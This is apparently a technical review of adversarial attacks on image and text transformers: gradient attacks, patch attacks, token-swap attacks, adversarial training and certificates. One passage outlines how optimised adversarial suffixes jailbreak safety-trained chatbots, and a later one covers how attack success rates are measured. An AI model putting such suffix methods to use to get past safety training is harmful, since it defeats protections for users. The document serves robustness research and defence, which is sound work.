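# Adversarial attacks on vision and language transformers, and certified defences against them

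## Adversarial examples, transformers and certificates: the basic ideas

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to change a machine-learning model's output in the way they want. A common example is a photograph with changes too faint to notice that make an image classifier put it in the wrong category. Similarly, a string of odd-looking text added after a request can lead a chatbot to answer it when it would otherwise refuse. Some defences are empirical, meaning that the only evidence for them is that the attacks people have tried against them failed. Others come with a certificate, which is a proof computed for one input that no change of a stated kind alters the output. This report covers transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models and many image classifiers.

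### The attack as an optimisation problem

Take a classifier with parameters $\theta$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that rises as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. Let $S$ be the perturbation set, the collection of changes assumed to lie within the attacker's power. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

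$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

If the classifier gives $x + \delta$ a label other than $y$, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example. The attacker cares about the label, but a label either flips or does not, and offers no slope to follow. The loss does have a slope. Its gradient with respect to the input lists how fast the loss rises as each input number changes, and anyone who has the model's weights can compute it with the same machinery that trains the network. (Adversarial training, a defence, trains the model on the inputs that such a search turns up.)

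Two groups found the phenomenon independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors computed a score from the keyword counts in a file, and the attack lowered that score while keeping the altered file within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. Deleting content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. A small neural network seemed much harder to evade because its score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, the attack got past the same network far more often.

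Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and turned the problem around. Instead of fixing a budget and looking for the most damage, they fixed the damage and looked for the smallest change $r$ that achieves it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $l$ is the label the attacker has chosen, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the valid range. With an approximate version of this search they made AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, label a series of quite different pictures "ostrich". Their experiments on handwritten digits show how special these changes are. For one small network, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, brought accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard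 deviation of 0.1 caused no errors at all in the same network. Testing a model on noisy inputs therefore reveals little about what a deliberate search would find.

### Perturbation sets

Everything that follows depends on $S$, because both attacks and proofs are relative to it. For images the commonest choice is a ball, all changes whose size stays below a radius $\varepsilon$. Size needs a definition, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of how sensitive networks are to their inputs, give the standard ones. For a change $\delta$ with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$,

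$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value in the image, however many values change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting every one of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of about 0.004 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.5. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. The first change is therefore the larger of the two in $\ell_2$ but the smaller in $\ell_\infty$, so a radius is meaningful only when its norm is stated.

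Visible patches involve a different kind of set, in which the attacker may change a small region in any way but nothing outside it. The survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) describes one example, the printed stickers of Brown and colleagues. A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of the image above, but its $\ell_\infty$ size can be as large as 1, the maximum, so a proof for an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.004 gives no guarantee against it.

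Text needs other measures. In a word-substitution set, the attacker may replace up to some number of words, usually each with a near-synonym from a list. Biggio and colleagues had already suggested such a cap for spam, since a spammer who rewrites too many words no longer conveys the intended message. Edit distance is broader because it also allows the text's length to change. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements (of characters, words or tokens) needed to turn one text into another.

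The remaining perturbation set, the appended suffix, is used mainly in attacks on chatbots. In safety training, developers teach a language model to refuse requests they judge harmful. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce what this training taught it to refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built jailbreaks by leaving the user's request unchanged and optimising only a string placed after it, called an adversarial suffix. The perturbation set is every suffix up to a given length. The suffix need not be inconspicuous or make sense, which is a large departure from the faint pixel changes with which the field began.

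### What the attacker knows and wants

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In practice, the weights and the gradients computed from them matter most. Few real attackers know this much about a commercial model. NIST studies the white-box case anyway because it tests a system against the worst adversary, one who also knows what defences are in place.

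A black-box attacker cannot see the model's weights. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes several kinds of black-box attack by what a query returns. Score-based attacks use the model's numerical confidence, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. An attacker can also run a white-box attack on their own surrogate model and hope that the result transfers to the target. Biggio and colleagues tried this on their PDF detectors, using surrogates built from only 100 files labelled by querying the target, and evaded the detectors only slightly less often than with full knowledge. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

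Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, like the ostrich. A targeted attack therefore minimises the loss for the chosen label instead of maximising the loss for the true one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, calls the two kinds "error-generic" and "error-specific". Forcing a language model to begin its reply with a chosen string is a targeted attack.

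### How a transformer processes its input

A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors, one for each token. In text, a token is a word or a fragment of one, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation and used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A learned table gives each token its vector, which has 512 numbers in the paper's base model.

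*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied nearly the same network to images. Its vision transformer cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ tokens. A 224 by 224 pixel image with $P = 16$ gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The model multiplies every patch by the same learned matrix to turn it into a vector. Language and vision transformers both then add a position vector to each token's vector, because the later steps would otherwise have no information about the tokens' order or position.

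Attention mixes the vectors. Stack the $n$ token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ be three learned matrices. Then $Q = XW^Q$ holds a "query" for each token, $K = XW^K$ a "key" and $V = XW^V$ a "value", and

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Here $K^T$ is the transpose of $K$, and $d_k$ is the length of each query and key. Entry $(i, j)$ of $QK^T$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, a score for how much token $j$ should count in the new vector for token $i$. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by $V$ makes row $i$ of the result a weighted average of all the values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate when $d_k$ is large. If the components of queries and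 keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to train on.

Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel (eight "heads" in the original transformer) and then passes each token's vector separately through a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, a vision transformer predicts its label from one extra token, and a language model computes a probability for every possible next token.

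Attention matters to an attacker because a single layer connects every position to every other, so a change to one patch can affect the vectors for the whole image at once. Language models that generate text block attention to later positions, but an adversarial suffix added to the prompt comes before the reply, so every token of the reply can still attend to it.

### Pixels move, tokens swap

Pixel values are practically continuous, so an attacker can change all of them slightly in the direction of the gradient. The patch vectors are linear functions of the pixels, so they also change only slightly. This doesn't work for text, because a small step along the gradient from a token's vector almost certainly leads to a point that matches no token. The attacker can only keep the token or replace it with another of the 37,000 in the vocabulary, which changes the vector abruptly.

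The resulting search is combinatorial. A suffix of 20 tokens from that vocabulary has about $10^{91}$ possible values, far too many to try, although only 740,000 suffixes differ from a given one by a single swap. Biggio and colleagues faced this problem in 2013 and proposed, as a compromise, choosing the permitted neighbour whose difference from the current input best aligns with the gradient.

The difference between images and text also matters for proofs of robustness. A guarantee about all changes below a small $\ell_2$ radius suits pixels. The same guarantee for token vectors covers no other text if every other token's vector lies outside the radius.

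### Robust, certifiable, correct

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, calls a classifier $f$ $\varepsilon$-robust at $x$ if $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A classifier is certifiable if some program can take $x$ and return a radius within which the prediction provably stays the same.

A network can be hard to attack without being easy to certify, and vice versa. Heavy training on distorted images may make a network hard to attack even if nobody can prove that it is. By contrast, a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$ is easy to certify, because the exact $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$, which takes one line of arithmetic. But if that distance is tiny, the classifier is easy to attack even though the certificate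 is valid.

An attack cannot replace a certificate because it gives only a lower bound on the maximum in the attacker's problem. It finds one damaging input, but as Mądry and colleagues concede, nobody can be sure that it is the most damaging one. A certificate needs a proof that bounds the loss, or a similar quantity, from above over all of $S$.

A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a cat "dog" with a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will also label every nearby picture of the cat "dog". Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true label during use, and no current method comes close to certifying it.

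### Measuring attacks and defences

Suppose a classifier processes ten images, and the perturbation set is an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The middle column below is normally unknown.

| Images | Label before the attack | Truly robust at $\varepsilon$ | Attack changes the label | Certificate at $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | correct | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | correct | yes | no | no |
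| 6 | correct | no | no | no |
| 7–8 | correct | no | yes | no |
| 9 | wrong | yes | not tried | yes |
| 10 | wrong | no | not tried | no |

Ordinary accuracy is 8 in 10. Robust accuracy, the share of images both correctly classified and truly robust, is 5 in 10 (images 1 to 5). Certified accuracy, the share both correctly classified and certified at the stated radius, is 4 in 10. It excludes image 5, which is robust but which the method fails to certify, and image 9, whose certificate is for a wrong label. Accuracy under attack is 6 in 10, higher than robust accuracy because the attack missed a change that would have flipped the label of image 6. In practice robust accuracy is unknown, but it is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack, both of which can be computed.

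The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Here it is 2 in 8, or 25%, if only correctly classified images count as attempts. Counting every wrong label among the ten images would instead give 40%.

This problem is worse for language models, because someone or something has to decide whether a reply counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call whatever makes that decision the judge, which may be a person, another language model or a simple program. Following Zou and colleagues, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. That rule counts pure gibberish as a success and a fully compliant reply that includes the word "illegal" as a failure.

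The number of attempts matters as much. If one attempt works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 and keeps the best will succeed about 92% of the time. Either figure could be correctly reported as the attack success rate for the same method against the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two rates are comparable only when they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures success accurately. They found well-cited jailbreak studies that don't meet these conditions.

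## Gradient attacks on images classified by vision transformers

The standard white-box attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in different ways. Researchers developed most of them before the vision transformer existed, for use against convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. These attacks work on transformers without modification, and a few newer attacks exploit attention directly.

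### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the simplest gradient attack in 2014. It treats the loss as a straight slope around the input $x$. With $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient,

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \textstyle\sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, each term in the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. The attack therefore moves every value by the full amount in the direction its gradient indicates:

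$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Under a linear approximation, the loss rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, where the sum runs over every value in the image.

A linear classifier shows how quickly that sum grows. Suppose it decides by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$ and takes 150,528 inputs, as many as a 224 by 224 colour image has, with a mean absolute weight of 0.01. Shifting each input by 1/255 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by

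$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two labels, this shift takes a prediction from 95% confidence to about 5%. Each input contributes only 0.00004, but all the contributions have the same sign, so they add up. Random noise of the same size does little harm because its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. If the weights were equal in size, the typical shift from noise would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller.

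### Projected gradient descent

A transformer's loss is curved, so the gradient at $x$ may point the wrong way by the time the attack has moved a distance $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method Mądry and colleagues used on their maximisation problem, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

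Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clip returns any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the edge of the permitted range. Take a pixel value of 0.500 with $\varepsilon = 0.010$ and $\alpha = 0.004$. Three upward steps take it to 0.504, 0.508 and 0.510, the last one cut short by the clip. If the sign of the gradient then changes, the next step brings it back to 0.506. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of one step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. (The attack climbs the loss despite its name, which fits if one thinks of it as descending the negative loss.)

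The extra steps make the attack much more effective. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) ran both attacks on a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, with changes of up to 3/255. The model misclassified 67.3% of images under the single-step attack and 100% under twenty steps of PGD.

### What Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack add

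Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2017 returns to the question Szegedy and colleagues had asked, which is how small a change can be and still alter the label. It replaces the requirement that the label change with a penalty, so that ordinary gradient methods can handle it. In its simplest untargeted form, it solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(0,\; Z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq y} Z_j(x+\delta)\big),$$

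where $Z_j$ is the network's score for label $j$ before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The penalty falls to zero once another label catches up with the true one. If $c$ is too small the label doesn't change, and if it is too large the attack distorts the image more than necessary, so the method searches over $c$. Using raw scores also helps when a network is very confident. The gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is then close to zero, while the difference between two scores can still have a clear slope.

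This attack outputs a distance instead of a success rate. Benz and colleagues found an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.468 for ViT-B/16 and 0.371 for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 0.468 changes each value by about 0.3/255.

All these attacks have settings, and a badly chosen step size can make a weak model look strong. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, avoids this by running four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a rescaled difference between scores. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can still find nearby adversarial examples when a network's gradients are uninformative.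 An image counts as surviving only if all four attacks fail. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications.

The difference can be large enough to change a ranking. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested Swin-S, a transformer that mostly restricts attention to local windows, with changes of up to 0.001. Its accuracy was 40.0% under PGD but only 7.9% under AutoAttack. ViT-S/16, which has ordinary global attention, went from 55.4% to 48.1%. (These figures are accuracies under attack, although most papers call them "robust accuracy".)

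### The gradient's path through attention

To find the gradient at the pixels, backpropagation works from the loss towards the input, one layer at a time. Consider a single attention head. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $v_j$ the value of token $j$, and $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ the head's output for token $i$. Suppose the later layers have already supplied $g_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$. Token $j$ can affect the loss through the content it contributes:

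$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij}\, g_i.$$

It can also affect how much attention it receives. With $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ for the score before the softmax,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\; g_i \cdot (v_j - o_i).$$

Raising this score increases the loss if token $j$'s value points further in the harmful direction than the average value that token $i$ currently receives. The gradients for the queries and keys follow from the definition of $s_{ij}$. The gradient for each input vector is the sum of its query, key and value gradients, each multiplied by the transpose of the corresponding learned matrix. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also pass the gradient directly from the layer's output to its input.

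Both formulas contain $a_{ij}$, so a patch that receives almost no attention in this head gets almost no gradient through it. The second formula also vanishes when $a_{ij}$ is near 1, because $o_i$ is then nearly equal to $v_j$. Small gradient steps therefore do little to redirect attention when the softmax weights are already close to 0 or 1, even where a large redirection would change the label.

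The last stage is the patch embedding. If patch $i$ has pixel values $x_i$, the model computes $z_i = E x_i + p_i$, where $E$ is the learned matrix and $p_i$ the position vector. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = E^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch border get their gradients from different vectors. In a small experiment with images of black stripes, Benz and colleagues saw square patches in the changes that an attack on a vision transformer made. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, embeds the 768 numbers in each patch as a vector of 384, so at least 384 independent directions of change per patch have no effect on the output, and the gradient has no component along them.

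### Attacks that concentrate on a few patches

PGD spreads a faint change over the whole image. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) noticed that such changes barely altered DeiT-S's attention maps. Their attack instead changes only a chosen patch $p$, or a few patches, each covering 1/196 of the image, but it can change the pixels there by any amount.

The attack first chooses the patch that has the most influence on the others. It adds up the attention each patch receives from all tokens and heads in the fifth layer and takes the highest total. Later layers are a worse guide, probably because their tokens already mix information from many patches. It then changes the pixels in that patch to increase

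$$J = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_l A_l(p),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $A_l(p)$ is the total attention patch $p$ receives in layer $l$, and $\alpha = 0.002$. The second term steers attention towards the altered patch. Sometimes attracting attention and causing a wrong label pull in opposite directions, meaning that the dot product of their gradients is negative. The attack then subtracts from the attention gradient its component along the classification gradient. It repeats the update 250 times.

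On 2,500 ImageNet photographs, changing one patch chosen by attention reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 6.25%, even with the attack's attention term switched off. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 24.00% when the attack chose the patch with the largest pixel gradients, the most effective choice against that network. Changing two patches reduced accuracy to 0.20% for DeiT-S and 6.65% for ResNet-50. The larger models were much closer after a one-patch change, at 22.12% for DeiT-B and 22.64% for ResNet-152, a difference of about 13 images.

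Most of the damage comes from the attacker's freedom to rewrite a whole token, and steering attention seems to add little. Adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B's accuracy only from 22.12% to 18.95%, and adding it without reconciling the gradients made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.46%. Choosing the patch at random still lowered DeiT-S's accuracy to 7.41%.

Fu and colleagues also varied how strong and how concentrated the change was, and the ranking of the two smaller networks reversed:

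| Change allowed | DeiT-S accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, each value by up to 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| One patch, each value by up to 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| One patch, no limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |
| 0.4% of pixels, all in one patch | 16.63% | 26.52% |
| 0.4% of pixels, anywhere in the image | 6.77% | 0.36% |

The transformer does better when the change is faint or scattered and worse when it is strong and fills a patch. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports a different ranking for another patch attack, which pastes up to four optimised texture patches onto each image, covering at most 10% of it. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. But DeiT-S's training had included CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with CutMix and random image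 distortions.

More recently, *Vision Transformers* (2025) studied realistic-looking patches and found both kinds of network vulnerable to the same attack. It tested the patches only digitally and did not compare them with patches of random noise. None of these experiments involved the certified defences against patches.

### Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

In 2021 several groups concluded that vision transformers were more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks. Shao and colleagues took publicly available models, each tuned by its own designers, and attacked 1,000 ImageNet images at four perturbation radii between 0.001 and 0.01. At 0.001, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ViT-S/16 to 48.1% and that of a version of ResNet-50 to 13.2%. The best convolutional network tested, which had an added form of attention, had 21.6% accuracy. At 0.01,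 every model's accuracy was at or near zero.

A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the altered picture in that format would round away the whole change. The transformers' lead is therefore clearest for changes that such a file cannot store. The attack is still a measure of the networks' sensitivity, but it is little guide to how they would fare against an attacker who submits photographs.

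Shao and colleagues attributed vision transformers' greater robustness over convolutional networks to their lower sensitivity to high-frequency patterns, such as fine textures and sharp edges. They generated perturbations with PGD, filtered them into high-frequency and low-frequency parts (the latter being gradual changes in brightness), and tested each part separately. At a radius of 0.01, the high-frequency part reduced accuracy to 3.3% for ResNet-50 and 33.4% for ViT-B/16, while the low-frequency part reduced it to 59.0% and 55.8%. Putting convolutional layers in front of ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001 from 39.8% to 27.7%, which fits the idea that convolutions encourage a network to rely on fine detail.

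Their own results also show how much training matters. A ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well when slightly altered, scored 59.8%, compared with 39.8% for the standard ViT-B/16 in the same test. That 20-point difference is larger than the 18-point difference between the standard ViT-B/16 and the best convolutional network.

Bai and colleagues controlled for more of these differences. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which have about 22 and 25 million parameters, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) each. The models' accuracy on unaltered images was 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a radius of 0.001, the transformer was only slightly more accurate, at 22.1% to ResNet-50's 17.8%. At 4/255, a more usual radius, both models' accuracy was zero.

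The way errors are counted can make one network look more robust than another. Benz and colleagues reported that transformers sometimes did worse than convolutional networks against very small changes. Under PGD at 0.1/255, a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone misclassified 44.9% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 35.8%. But the transformer had misclassified 20.8% before the attack, against 7.0% for ResNet-50. The attack flipped similar shares of the images each network had originally classified correctly, about 30% for the transformer and 31% for ResNet-50.

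Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, questioned whether attacks on pixels were a neutral test. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They used a loss modelled on Carlini and Wagner's to alter the pixels, the magnitudes or the phases, and compared the attacks at equal image quality. Altering pixels was most effective against the ResNets, while altering phases was most effective against the standard vision transformers and Swin-B, mainly through low frequencies. Kim and colleagues' attack could search for harmful low-frequency changes directly, whereas Shao and colleagues had only filtered changes that PGD had already found.

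The ranking also depended on attack strength. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to the pixel attack, but less robust to the phase and magnitude attacks. When the changes were very faint, with a typical size below roughly 1/255 per value, the standard vision transformers and DeiT-S were about as robust as ResNets to the phase and magnitude attacks, and all the transformers were more robust to the pixel attack. The trends were similar when all the models were trained on the same dataset.

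Reviews from 2026 no longer treat robustness as an inherent advantage of transformers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) attributes many early claims to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks, and repeats the finding about phase. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise cites Bai and colleagues' finding that transformers have no inherent advantage when both architectures are trained under the same setup. Both papers base this conclusion on the earlier experiments, so they add little new evidence.

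Researchers disagree about what a fair comparison would be. Shao and colleagues object that a common training recipe may suit one design better than another, and prefer to compare models that their designers have tuned separately. That is the right test for someone choosing between finished models, but it cannot show that attention causes the difference, because the training also differs.

### Adversarial training and its results

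At 4/255 the comparison between ordinarily trained networks is pointless, since both fail completely. Adversarial training makes it meaningful again by training the network on attacked images. It seeks weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. In practice each update begins with a few steps of PGD on the current batch of images, followed by a change to the weights that lowers the loss on the results. A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to every update.

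Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on adversarial images made with a one-step attack at $\varepsilon = 4/255$. In their first attempt, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD, because strong image distortions combined with adversarial changes made the training examples too hard. Introducing the distortions gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. DeiT-S then kept 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.41% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 normally uses the activation function ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Replacing it with GELU, the smooth function used in DeiT-S, raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 35.51%. The two networks still had different optimisers and image distortions, so this result shows parity between two well-tuned recipes rather than under identical training. Adversarial training also lowered DeiT-S's accuracy on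 unaltered images to 66.50%, about ten points below its accuracy with ordinary training.

Transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks to become robust to attacks. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to transformers having to learn that nearby pixels belong together, because they have no built-in assumption that they do. The effect is clear on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, where convolutional WideResNets long held the best results. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers with 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Their ViT-B/2's accuracy under 40 steps of PGD rose from 56.85% with only the original training images to 73.77% when nine in every ten images were synthetic.

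Their best model, ViT-L/2, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, while the leading WideResNet on the RobustBench leaderboard had 71.07%. Part of that lead comes from longer training, since ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs and the WideResNet for 2,000. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 had reached 72.17% and the smaller ViT-B/2 71.31%. By comparison, an ordinarily trained WideResNet in one of RobustBench's $\ell_2$ tables has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack.

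Wu and colleagues note that transformer-based models already led the leaderboard on ImageNet, which has far more training images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a very large vision transformer, ViT-g, on a web-scale dataset and beat the previous $\ell_\infty$ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also claim a state-of-the-art ImageNet result. They first train the network to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones with 75% of the patches missing, which saves computation because the encoder processes only the remaining quarter.

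Singh, Croce and Hein found that replacing the patch embedding with a few convolutional layers made adversarially trained networks more robust to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations not used in training. Shao and colleagues had earlier found that convolutional layers reduced robustness, but in networks that were not adversarially trained.

None of these accuracies is guaranteed. Adversarial training protects against the changes that a short search finds on the training images, but a longer or different search may find others on a new image. With the same weights, Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained DeiT-S kept 43.95% accuracy under five steps of PGD, 40.32% under a hundred steps and 35.50% under AutoAttack, and a stronger attack could lower its accuracy further.

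## Token-level attacks on text classifiers and language models

Projected gradient descent does not carry over to text, because its small steps from a token's vector lead to points that match no token. Rounding each point to the nearest token rarely helps. If the closest other token lies at distance $d$, any step shorter than $d/2$ rounds back to the original token. A longer step may reach a different token, but it can also leave the region where the gradient accurately predicts how the loss changes. Most attacks on text therefore use the gradient only to score the tokens in the vocabulary and then swap one in.

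### Estimating the effect of a swap

Write the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, holding a 1 for the token present and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the model's embedding table gives the token's vector $e_i$. If the loss were a straight slope, as the fast gradient sign method assumes, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at that position would change it by

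$$L(b) - L(a) \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every token position, and estimating how each possible swap changes the loss then takes only a dot product. Many papers write this estimate as the difference between two entries of the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack a character-level news classifier, which combined convolutional and recurrent layers and was not a transformer. The attack can also insert or delete a character, which it treats as a series of swaps because the later characters in the word shift by one position. To combine several changes, it uses a beam search that keeps the ten most promising altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each and extends them by one more change.

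When it could change up to 10% of an article's characters, HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of articles. At a confidence threshold of 50%, it changed only 4.18% of the characters on average. The changes had little effect on crowd workers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% on the original articles to 85.71% on the altered ones.

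Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried to train classifiers to resist the attack. HotFlip succeeded 98.16% of the time against an ordinary classifier and 69.32% against one trained on HotFlip's swaps. Training with adversarial noise on the character vectors, the closest equivalent of adversarial training on images, lowered the rate only to 87.43%, so robustness to small changes in the vectors transferred poorly to real changes in text.

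Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, removed the need for a new search on every input. A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. The search uses the same estimate but averages the gradient over many inputs. In one test, they used SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Triggers reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where it does follow. A trigger can work this widely only if the model relies on cues that recur throughout the dataset, and they used triggers to confirm that SNLI models exploit such biases.

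### Synonyms and mixtures of tokens

Changing a word is more likely to alter a sentence's meaning than changing a letter. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review ought to change the label, so a classifier that changes its prediction is correct. Attacks on word-level classifiers therefore restrict which words can be swapped. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with similar vectors and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. With one or two such swaps, they could change the label of only 41 reviews, or 2% of those that a convolutional sentiment classifier had labelled correctly. Some of these swaps replaced a positive word in an otherwise scathing review with an even more positive one.

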